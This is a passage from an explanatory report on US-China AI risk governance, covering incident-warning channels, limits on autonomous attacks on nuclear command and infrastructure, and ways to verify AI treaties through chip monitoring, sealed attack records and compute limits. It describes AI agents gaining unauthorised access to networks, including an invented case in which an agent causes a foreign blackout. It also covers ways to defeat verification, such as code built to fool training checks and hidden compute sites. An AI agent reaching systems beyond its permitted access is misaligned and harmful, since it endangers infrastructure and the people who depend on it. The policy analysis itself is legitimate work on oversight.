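The threshold for a warning is hard to set because a low one could produce too many notices and a high one could miss serious incidents. Triolo expects one likely trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. A company can easily apply this test without knowing whether it has caused any harm. However, OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unintended actions by its agents, and officials who receive that many notices a year may stop treating them as urgent. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also speaking to VOA, expects governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people, property or the economy, for instance when an AI system hacks a hospital by mistake and forces it to close. That would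 produce few notices, but a company may not know that it has caused such damage, as with the company in the invented case that didn't know it had caused a blackout.

A workable rule could require immediate notice of any unauthorised entry into a listed kind of system, such as a power grid, a hospital or a military network, whether or not the agent did damage. Serious harm anywhere else would also require immediate notice. Lesser intrusions could go into a monthly summary. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson would add that an incident affecting nuclear command and control, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

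Someone who understands both computer networks and diplomacy also has to be available to answer at any hour. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The two governments have failed to combine these skills before. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that at their talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the American side sent technical experts and the Chinese side sent political and foreign policy officials.

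### The military working group

The same summit sped up separate work on communication between the two armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 as the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* reports that a Chinese defence ministry spokesman called this the group's fourth meeting. Defense-Aerospace reproduces an American announcement of the first, held by video in October 2020. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post, calls the November meeting the group's first, but it was only the first since China announced on 26 September that the two sides would hurry to finish a memorandum on crisis communication.

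The US and Chinese militaries have held only four of these meetings in six years. In 2020 they agreed that they needed timely communication in a crisis and an assessment afterwards. In 2026, according to the Pentagon, they discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement, and neither side's reported remarks mentioned AI. The delegations were fairly junior, led by a principal director in the Pentagon's policy office and the deputy head of a bureau in the Chinese military's international office.

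The military group still matters for AI, because the people who raise an alert level or order a counter-attack work for the armed forces. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, on which an officer could tell the other side that an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message might be the most useful, because an officer can send it 30 minutes into an incident, before anyone in Washington knows the cause, and it gives Beijing some reason to wait. Washington and Beijing haven't adopted his proposal, and other experts doubt that the existing military channel could work in a crisis this fast.

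### Targets that a machine may not choose to attack

Sisson and Jiang also propose limits on deliberate operations, in two papers published before the September summit. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would draw red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care.

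Sisson's rule restricts who starts the attack, so a general could still order an AI system to black out a city. The rule is easier for armed forces to accept because they keep every option they have now. Jiang's named sectors are clearer than "strategically important", which each side could interpret to suit itself. But one of his sectors includes bank payroll systems, and an attack on one of those is unlikely to cause nuclear war, so his list would need some test of scale.

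Both proposals leave difficult cases unresolved. In the invented case, automated defences struck American servers without a human order, and their owner would say that they were responding to an attack. A rule that covered only the first attack would miss the exchange that Jiang fears most. Espionage is a harder case, because hackers who enter a command network to read messages need much the same access as hackers who mean to disable it, and the victim can't tell which it has found. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers were already inside American energy, water and transport networks, which China denies. A red line around infrastructure would therefore affect things that governments may already be doing.

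A similar norm dates from 2015, when a UN expert group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The norm is voluntary, and the words "knowingly" and "intentionally" leave out an agent that nobody told to attack. The two new proposals wouldn't have prevented the invented blackout either, since no government was involved, but they could make a notice more natural. If both governments had promised that no machine would attack a grid on its own, each would expect an explanation as soon as one did.

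### Two nuclear precedents

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. Each also promised to notify the other if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could create the same risk. An AI agent tampering with a warning radar would fit the second promise fairly well. The country that detects the interference must give the notice, even if it suspects the other side.

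Governments have a mixed record of warning each other about nuclear incidents, and they have kept some incidents secret. After the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979, which newspapers soon reported, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Jimmy Carter to complain about the danger, and Washington rejected the complaint. The Soviet Union didn't tell the Americans about its own false alarm in 1983, which became public only in the 1990s. Each government could argue that an error it had caught in time created no risk of war, because the agreement lets the country that may want to hide an error decide whether it was serious enough to report. Notification worked better in October 1986, when a missile exploded in its tube aboard the Soviet submarine K-219 off Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev promptly told Ronald Reagan and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch.

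After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months. It applies when an accident releases or may release radioactivity that could matter for safety in another country. The state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, "forthwith". The convention lists what the notice should contain, including the time, place, likely cause, weather and expected spread, and requires each party to name a contact point that is always available. More than 120 states have joined.

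Japan contacted the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in 2011, but a week later the agency's head flew to Tokyo to ask for fuller and faster information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak plant there was the source. The doses in Europe were harmless, so the release may have been below the threshold for reporting under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

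| | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention | 2026 channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war | Releases that could affect safety in another country | Not published |
| Deadline | Immediately | "Forthwith" | Not published |
| Contents | Not listed | Listed | Not published |
| Who sends it | Either government | The state where the accident happened | Not published |

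The 1986 convention is the better model for an AI agreement because it settled in advance what a warning must contain and who the contacts are. But the convention has an advantage that an AI agreement would lack. Radioactivity drifts across borders and other countries can measure it, so a government that stays silent expects to be found out. The victim may never notice an AI agent that reads files and leaves, so a government would be much more tempted to stay silent about one.

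In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed offices in each capital that exchange notices, and in 2013 they agreed to communicate about cyber crises through them too. War on the Rocks reports that Barack Obama used this hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. The channel could only deliver the accusation, and Russia kept denying it.

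### Secrets, lies and unanswered calls

An honest notice reveals what the victim can detect and how quickly, and what the sender's agents can do. In the invented case, the company would help the Chinese grid operator most by telling it which flaw the company's agent used. China could then repair the flaw, but its hackers could also use it against American utilities with the same software. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

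A government could also lie, calling a deliberate attack an accident to gain a few hours. As a hypothetical example, suppose Beijing detects 100 serious intrusions, half of them accidents and half attacks. The sender's government reports 90% of the accidents and falsely reports 30% of the attacks as accidents. Beijing then receives 60 notices, 45 of them true, so a notice raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 50% to 75%. That is useful, but few leaders would rely on it if their missile force were at risk.

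The greater danger is that Beijing misreads silence. Under the same assumptions, 40 intrusions bring no notice, of which 35 are attacks and five are accidents, so Beijing would be right to treat silence as a sign of attack. But if companies are slow to report and Washington learns of only one accident in five in time to pass it on, 40 accidents and 35 attacks bring no notice. A Chinese leader who still trusted the promised rate would read each silence as a seven-in-eight chance of attack, when more than half of the unreported intrusions were accidents. A channel that opens before the reporting laws exist could therefore be worse than none, unless both sides say how little they expect to know in the first hours.

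Details such as server addresses and exact times do little to show that an incident was an accident, because a deliberate attacker would know them too. Better evidence is something an attacker would hate to give up, such as the flaw itself or access to the company's engineers. The two countries could agree to share information in two stages. Within minutes, the country giving the warning would report that an AI agent caused the incident and that it has stopped the agent, and would name a person to call. It would provide the more sensitive evidence within a day or so.

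The third objection is that the other country won't answer a warning call. China suspended the military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China and the United States agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News. In February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air also stopped in August 2022 and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Beijing has repeatedly cut off or refused contact when it is angry, which is when an unexplained blackout would be most dangerous.

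A government can, however, send a warning in writing, without a conversation. The Washington-Moscow hotline began as a teleprinter, partly because text is harder to misunderstand than a hurried phone call through interpreters. A written AI notice could go to a staffed civilian office that stays open whatever the two armed forces are doing, and the recipient could read it without the political embarrassment of taking a call. It is unknown whether China would keep such an office open during a crisis over Taiwan, and neither government has said that it would.

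## How compliance could be checked

Governments must decide whether to believe each other's promises to limit AI. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping its commitment, worked fairly well for large nuclear missiles because they are hard to hide and inspectors can count them. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, inspectors also measured neutrons to tell one type of missile from another. Experts can check such measurements against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no equivalent. A drone's autonomy may depend on a program that its owner can load in minutes, after the inspector has left.

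### Inspecting 200 drones out of 1,000

Suppose a treaty lets an army keep 1,000 armed drones if a person approves every attack, and the army secretly loads autonomous attack software onto ten of them. Inspectors pick 200 drones at random and always recognise the software when they see it. Each altered drone has an 80% chance of not being picked, so the chance that the inspectors miss all ten is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and the chance that they find at least one is about 89%.

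| Altered drones | Drones inspected | Circumstances | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | As above | 89% |
| 10 | 260 | As above | 95% |
| 10 | 200 | The test misses half of the altered drones it examines | 65% |
| 1 | 200 | As above, with a perfect test | 20% |
| 10 | 1,000 | The army loads the software after the inspection | 0% |

Inspecting more drones doesn't help if the army can install autonomous attack software afterwards. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann therefore calls advance confirmation that a drone can't attack autonomously "virtually impossible". In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds that armed forces would consider it much too intrusive to let inspectors read the software. A ban on all armed drones would be far easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But about 40 countries already own armed drones,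 and he doesn't expect them to give these up soon.

### Sealed records of each attack

The alternative is to check attacks after they happen. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to do this for a treaty that requires a human decision behind every use of force:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
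2. Software calculates a hash of this file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. A second box on the weapon records when it fired and receives the station's code by radio.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes, and the army keeps the files.
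5. Months later, the organisation selects an attack, asks for the file and calculates its hash again. If the two codes match, the army hasn't changed the file.

This makes random sampling useful again, because an army can't rewrite the record of an old attack. If 50 of its 10,000 attacks were made without a human command, a review of 500 random records would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of the 50. The ten Ukrainian drones that reportedly attacked after losing contact with their operators would have left a gap in the records, since they couldn't have exchanged codes with a control station. Altmann also suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

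A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the software sealed it. An army could still stage the video, or order an operator to approve every request without looking. The file would at least show whether the operator took 20 seconds or ten minutes to decide. An army could also fly unregistered drones with no glass box, and reviewers would learn of these only from wreckage or witnesses. If a treaty allowed some autonomous weapons under conditions, the file would have to record the area, duration and target type that the commander set, instead of a command for each target.

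Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible because armies already record their remote attacks. He also says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and test the equipment. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more pessimistic about weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today, and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

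### Nuclear command systems

No nuclear-armed state will let a rival inspect its command networks, because the access that would reassure the rival would also expose weaknesses it could exploit in a war, and might show it how to blind a warning system. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this trade-off explains why arms control is so rare. Without inspections, there are three weaker forms of evidence about AI in NC3.

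One way to check compliance is to read published doctrine. Outsiders can compare versions and ask about changes, such as the sentence on human control that the United States dropped from its political declaration on military AI in 2023. Doctrine shows what a government is willing to be held to, but it gives little evidence of what software its military uses.

Governments can also observe each other's exercises, or at least announce their own. A 1989 agreement commits the United States and Russia to notify each other of one major strategic exercise a year. Governments could go further and invite foreign officers to a drill in which a mock command post receives a false warning and the crew has to question it. This would show that such a procedure exists and that somebody has practised it. But *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop, cautions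 that such observation doesn't normally produce full transparency, because states are reluctant to reveal everything they can do.

The third form is an exchange of procedures. The best precedent is from the end of 1999, when Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together at an air base in Colorado, in case the millennium bug caused a false alarm. Neither country had to open its own command network. The two governments agreed the next year to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Officers at a similar centre could compare what each side does when its satellites and radars give conflicting readings, and which decisions need a second person, but they could not discover a function that the other side had chosen to hide.

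### Power plants

For civilian reactors, much of the evidence already exists in licensing records, which describe a plant's safety equipment and the changes the regulator has approved. If the rules require an AI model to stay fixed while in use, an inspector can compare the hash of the installed version with that of the licensed version. The inspector can also ask the crew to show that the plant's safety functions work with every AI component switched off.

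Foreign experts could then check the national regulator's work. The IAEA already sends teams to review how a plant operates, usually for about three weeks, and separate teams to review regulators. These teams could ask for a list of AI components and sit in on a drill. But they come only when a government invites them, and it can ignore their recommendations. The peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety have a similar weakness. Still, a plant owner who conceals an AI tool gains some money at most and risks losing the licence, so neglect is more likely than elaborate deception.

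### Counting chips

Proposals to limit the training of frontier models usually focus on computer chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking compliance into watching the chips at known sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones.

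Inspectors could start with known data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's gates as highly feasible within two years, citing the START nuclear treaty, under which inspectors watched the gates of missile plants. Owners might also have to prove where their chips are. Trusted servers would send each chip a coded question and time the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server.

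It is much harder to establish what the chips are computing. Under one proposal, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose an interval, and a data centre that both governments trust repeats that part of the training to see whether it produces the next copy. Sensors also measure how much power the chips use during the original training. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, the chips had little capacity left for anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that hasn't been through formal peer review, warns that a developer might design code and data to fool the repeat test.

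Software can also classify a chip's work from its power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports 95% accuracy at recognising AI training, but nobody has systematically tested the method against an owner who disguises the work. Researchers are starting to examine this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including some of training hidden inside work declared as something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for a device that records a cluster's traffic, but does not address undeclared chips.

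| Check | When it could work | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres and chip factories | Now | Ansari |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Now, with uncertain results | Baker and colleagues |
| Locating chips by timing their replies | Soon, without new research | Ansari |
| Network taps and power sensors | Later; owners could get around them today | Baker and colleagues |
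| Meters built into chips | After 18 months to 4 years of development, plus about 4 years to spread | Ansari |
| Enforcing rules on what data centres compute | Not today; within about 5 years with serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Training runs that need several governments' electronic approval | Speculative, with no prototype | Ansari |

An inspector could therefore count chips this year but couldn't reliably tell whether they were training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Rules about what a model can do would be even harder to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, acknowledges in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so even inspectors who knew which model they were examining might not know how dangerous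 it was.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at MIRI, is the strictest detailed proposal. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban might last decades, and it would cover a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and members could respond to violations with sanctions and eventually by disrupting projects in other ways.

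Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher, which matters a great deal for verification. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half an H100's peak.

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | What outsiders could see |
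|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Very large cooling plant, difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Chillers like those of a hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 320 years | A 12-metre container |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 2 years | 2,000 years | Nothing distinctive |

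Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can mostly find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. They rely on a single open study, in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. They can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public records also leave gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

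Satellites are therefore a reasonable way to check compliance with a ban at 10²⁷, since a site too small for them to detect would need more than three years to break it. They are nearly useless for a ban at 10²⁴, which a site with 1,000 chips could break in less than two weeks. Splitting a training run between several small sites would make either ban harder to check by satellite, and Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines another way of hiding chips, although it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data center at the scale needed.

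The looser limit would become less effective as algorithms improve and get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of today's 10²⁷ runs in a little over six years. Their draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general AI, which is its most controversial provision.

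To verify limits on AI research, a government would have to check on researchers, because it can't count ideas. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including some aimed at secret projects, but ranks them only informally. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects. If each participant has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 200 has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, compared with 18% for a team of 20. The chance would be much lower in a state that picks its staff for loyalty and threatens their families.

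Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of the drawbacks. The world would lose benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. This will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is close and likely to escape control, and the evidence for loss of control is still disputed. The draft also concentrates on training. Scher and colleagues accept that if a company has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, governments would need more invasive controls on running it. They don't claim that the political will exists, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

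### What nuclear safeguards have caught and missed

The usual model for an AI inspectorate is the IAEA's safeguards system, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. This system is separate from the agency's work on reactor safety. Inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

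IAEA safeguards are good at checking what a country has declared, but they have missed undeclared work. In 1992 inspectors in North Korea found from samples that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran part of a secret enrichment programme at Tuwaitha, where inspectors regularly checked declared material but did not see what was happening in other buildings. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Libya's secret programme came to light in 2003 through intelligence and its own admission. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor.

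After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites and information. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had significant ones. This is grounds for some optimism, but governments choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, and one that plans to cheat has a reason to refuse. There may also have been failures that nobody discovered.

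AI inspectors would face the same weakness with undeclared sites and would have less evidence to find. Uranium particles can cling to a building for years, and inspectors found some at the bombed Syrian site. A room full of chips keeps no such trace of the model it trained, and its owner can copy that model to another country in hours. The quantities would also make detection harder, since MIRI's limit of 16 chips is less than a millionth of the world's stock. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties and recommends combining three layers of inspection for an AI treaty.

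### How much certainty is enough

In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that neither number came from science. Seismologists could estimate how often they would confuse an earthquake with an explosion, but how much doubt to accept was a political decision. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

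He expects AI to make this harder. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then demand greater certainty, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis could worsen this cycle, because a rival could combine harmless-looking records of chip use with satellite images and hiring data to work out a laboratory's plans.

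Daley would start with a more modest agreement than MIRI's. The United States and China would only declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He wants inspection tools that reveal whether a run complies and as little as possible about anything else, but says whether they could withstand a hostile state is still conjecture. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods for the later nuclear test ban before governments agreed on it, and he thinks AI needs the same joint work in much shorter cycles. Inspectors would also need to detect a banned run before the developer has finished and copied the model, and a site with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day.

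### Promises that nobody can check

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers. States gave up little by keeping those promises. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a government may break a ban when it believes the weapon is valuable and expects no one to check.

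An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a hawkish American think tank, claims that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". This is an opinion, which the essay supports with historical analogies. The essay is more convincing when it argues that independent courts would hold the American government to a treaty more strictly than China's Communist Party would hold itself. That difference justifies asking for verification, but it is a poor reason to refuse all commitments, since some promises require the honest side to give up very little.

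Even a pledge that can't be verified can give a soldier or engineer a public rule to cite when refusing an order or reporting a breach. It affects what an army buys and trains for, because a military that plans to break the rule must hide the plan from many of its own people. It gives other governments something specific to complain about. But it shouldn't persuade a rival to lower its guard. In the model of the AI race described earlier, a one-sided promise did much less good when the rival didn't believe it.

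The best way to judge a pledge to limit military AI is by what an honest government loses if the other side cheats. It loses almost nothing by keeping a human in charge of nuclear launch, since a leader has little to gain from a machine that could start a war without asking. But a government that gave up autonomous drones in wartime could lose battles if its enemy kept them, so states at war are unlikely to accept that limit without a way to check compliance. The most developed method for checking it is Altmann's sealed records, which had not yet been tested in hardware when he described them in 2024.

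## Which bodies can set the rules, and with what force

The forum governments choose for negotiating limits on AI has a large effect on what they can agree. Generally, the more countries join, the less they accept. The major military powers may well take part in a forum where every government must agree, but the text will contain little that any of them dislikes. A group made up only of willing governments can go much further, though its rules will bind only its members.

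### Who can block a text

The CCW's consensus rule lets any one state block a text. The same rule governs the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva that has produced no treaty since the nuclear test ban talks of the mid-1990s. Unanimity is hard to reach in a large group even without a determined opponent. If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28%.

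The UN General Assembly decides by majority, or by two-thirds on important questions, and counts only the states that vote yes or no. It can therefore adopt a text that one or a few countries have blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India stopped the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the nuclear test ban treaty, and Australia took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

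A General Assembly vote to adopt a treaty only opens it for signature. Russia and China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty. China joined seven years later, Russia never has, and the United States signed but then announced that it would not ratify. The test ban treaty faced a second veto because its text requires 44 named states to ratify it before it takes effect. In 2025 the Assembly was still urging the last nine to do so, according to resolutions reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A treaty on military AI that required every major power to ratify could stall in the same way, but one that required only 40 ratifications could take effect without them.

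The Security Council is the only body that can bind countries that never agreed to a rule. A decision needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. In 2004 the Council passed resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from armed groups. It could conceivably pass a similar resolution on autonomous weapons, since none of the five wants militias to have them, but it could limit the five members' own nuclear command systems only if all five wanted it to.

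The last route is a coalition, in which the governments that want a rule negotiate it among themselves and invite others to join. Governments outside the coalition cannot block the text but do not have to follow it.

| Route | Who can block a text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus (CCW) | Any participant | States that join |
| General Assembly vote | Half of those voting, or a third on important questions | No state; a treaty adopted this way binds those that join |
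| Security Council | Any permanent member, or any seven members together | All UN members |
| Coalition | Nobody outside it | States that join |

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In the autumn of 1995 the CCW's parties met in Vienna to deal with two weapons, with very different results. One was a portable laser that could burn an enemy's retina from far away. China was offering one for sale that year, and the United States was developing another. Sweden and the Red Cross had wanted a ban since the 1980s. The Pentagon resisted until it changed its policy in September, and the conference adopted a protocol the following month.

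The protocol covers only lasers designed to blind, not those that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, even if one of these blinds somebody by accident. About 110 states have joined, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States cancelled its weapon, and nobody is known to have used a similar one on a large scale. This is the best result that consensus has produced for a new weapon, and it came when the most important opponent had already decided that it could do without it.

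The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not agree on a text about anti-personnel mines until May 1996, and it still allowed armies to use mines that were detectable and either lay in marked fields or disabled themselves. Canada then invited governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997, outside the UN system. Delegates negotiated the ban in Oslo under a rule that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and more time to comply, but the other delegations refused, and it stayed out of the treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed, and Russia, China, India and Pakistan were not among them.

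The convention banning anti-personnel mines now has about 160 parties, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It also seems to have affected countries that never joined, though this is harder to show. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by the campaign that pushed for the ban, now lists about a dozen. Legal trade in them has almost disappeared. The United States is known to have used only one since 1991. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty changed what countries outside it considered acceptable.

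Some of this restraint would have happened anyway. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't fully explain its behavior. The treaty influenced it more directly through its allies, which had joined and could no longer help it use mines. Norway, for instance, had the Americans remove the mines they stored there. But countries outside the treaty remained free to change course. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with them. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013, then rose to about 6,300 in 2024, when Myanmar and Syria, neither a party to the treaty, were among the worst affected.

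### A landmine-style treaty for autonomous weapons

The support looks sufficient. In December 2025 the Assembly's annual resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations. But Assembly votes are a poor guide to how many governments would join a treaty. On the same day 119 states supported the resolution on the nuclear ban treaty, which only 74 had joined. The resolution on the mine ban treaty got 159 votes, and that treaty has about as many parties. Membership of a treaty on autonomous weapons could fall anywhere between these two cases, and which countries stay out matters more than how many join.

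The six opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. These 13 countries include five of the best-known exporters of armed drones: the United States, China, Israel, Türkiye and Iran. Several big producers also stayed out of the mine ban, but mines are cheap and simple, and in 1996 the Red Cross could argue, with support from retired officers, that their military value was limited. That would be hard to argue about drones that keep working when an enemy jams their radio link.

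Stigma would probably work less well too. A mine victim's injuries show what kind of weapon caused them, but a strike by an autonomous drone can look exactly like one by a piloted drone, so campaigners and journalists would often be unable to show that a government had used an autonomous one. Pressure through alliances is more promising. If Germany or the Netherlands joined a ban on drones that hunt people, American commanders would have to plan for European bases and partners that couldn't support such drones. That would matter to American forces, which expect to fight alongside allies, but hardly at all to Russia.

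The mine ban is weakening under the strain of war. Five European countries have left the convention, and Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending it, although the text does not provide for suspension and other parties objected. The resolution supporting the ban still passed in December 2025 with only Russia voting against, but 19 countries abstained.

A coalition treaty on autonomous weapons would, at least at first, bind the states least likely to build the most dangerous ones. It could still be worth having, because it would fix a definition and require its parties to criminalize breaches and stop companies on their territory from supplying parts. It might also draw in outsiders later, as the Arms Trade Treaty drew in China. The risk is that the major powers might then feel free to ignore the subject. Since the CCW's group will recommend a legal form only in 2028, supporters can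 keep the coalition as a fallback until then. If they do negotiate outside the CCW, a narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be the best candidate, because it most resembles the mine ban.

### The military AI summits

Governments have formed coalitions on military AI, but the resulting agreements are not legally binding. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries endorsed the text from each of the first two summits, held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both texts, while China endorsed the first and declined to endorse the second.

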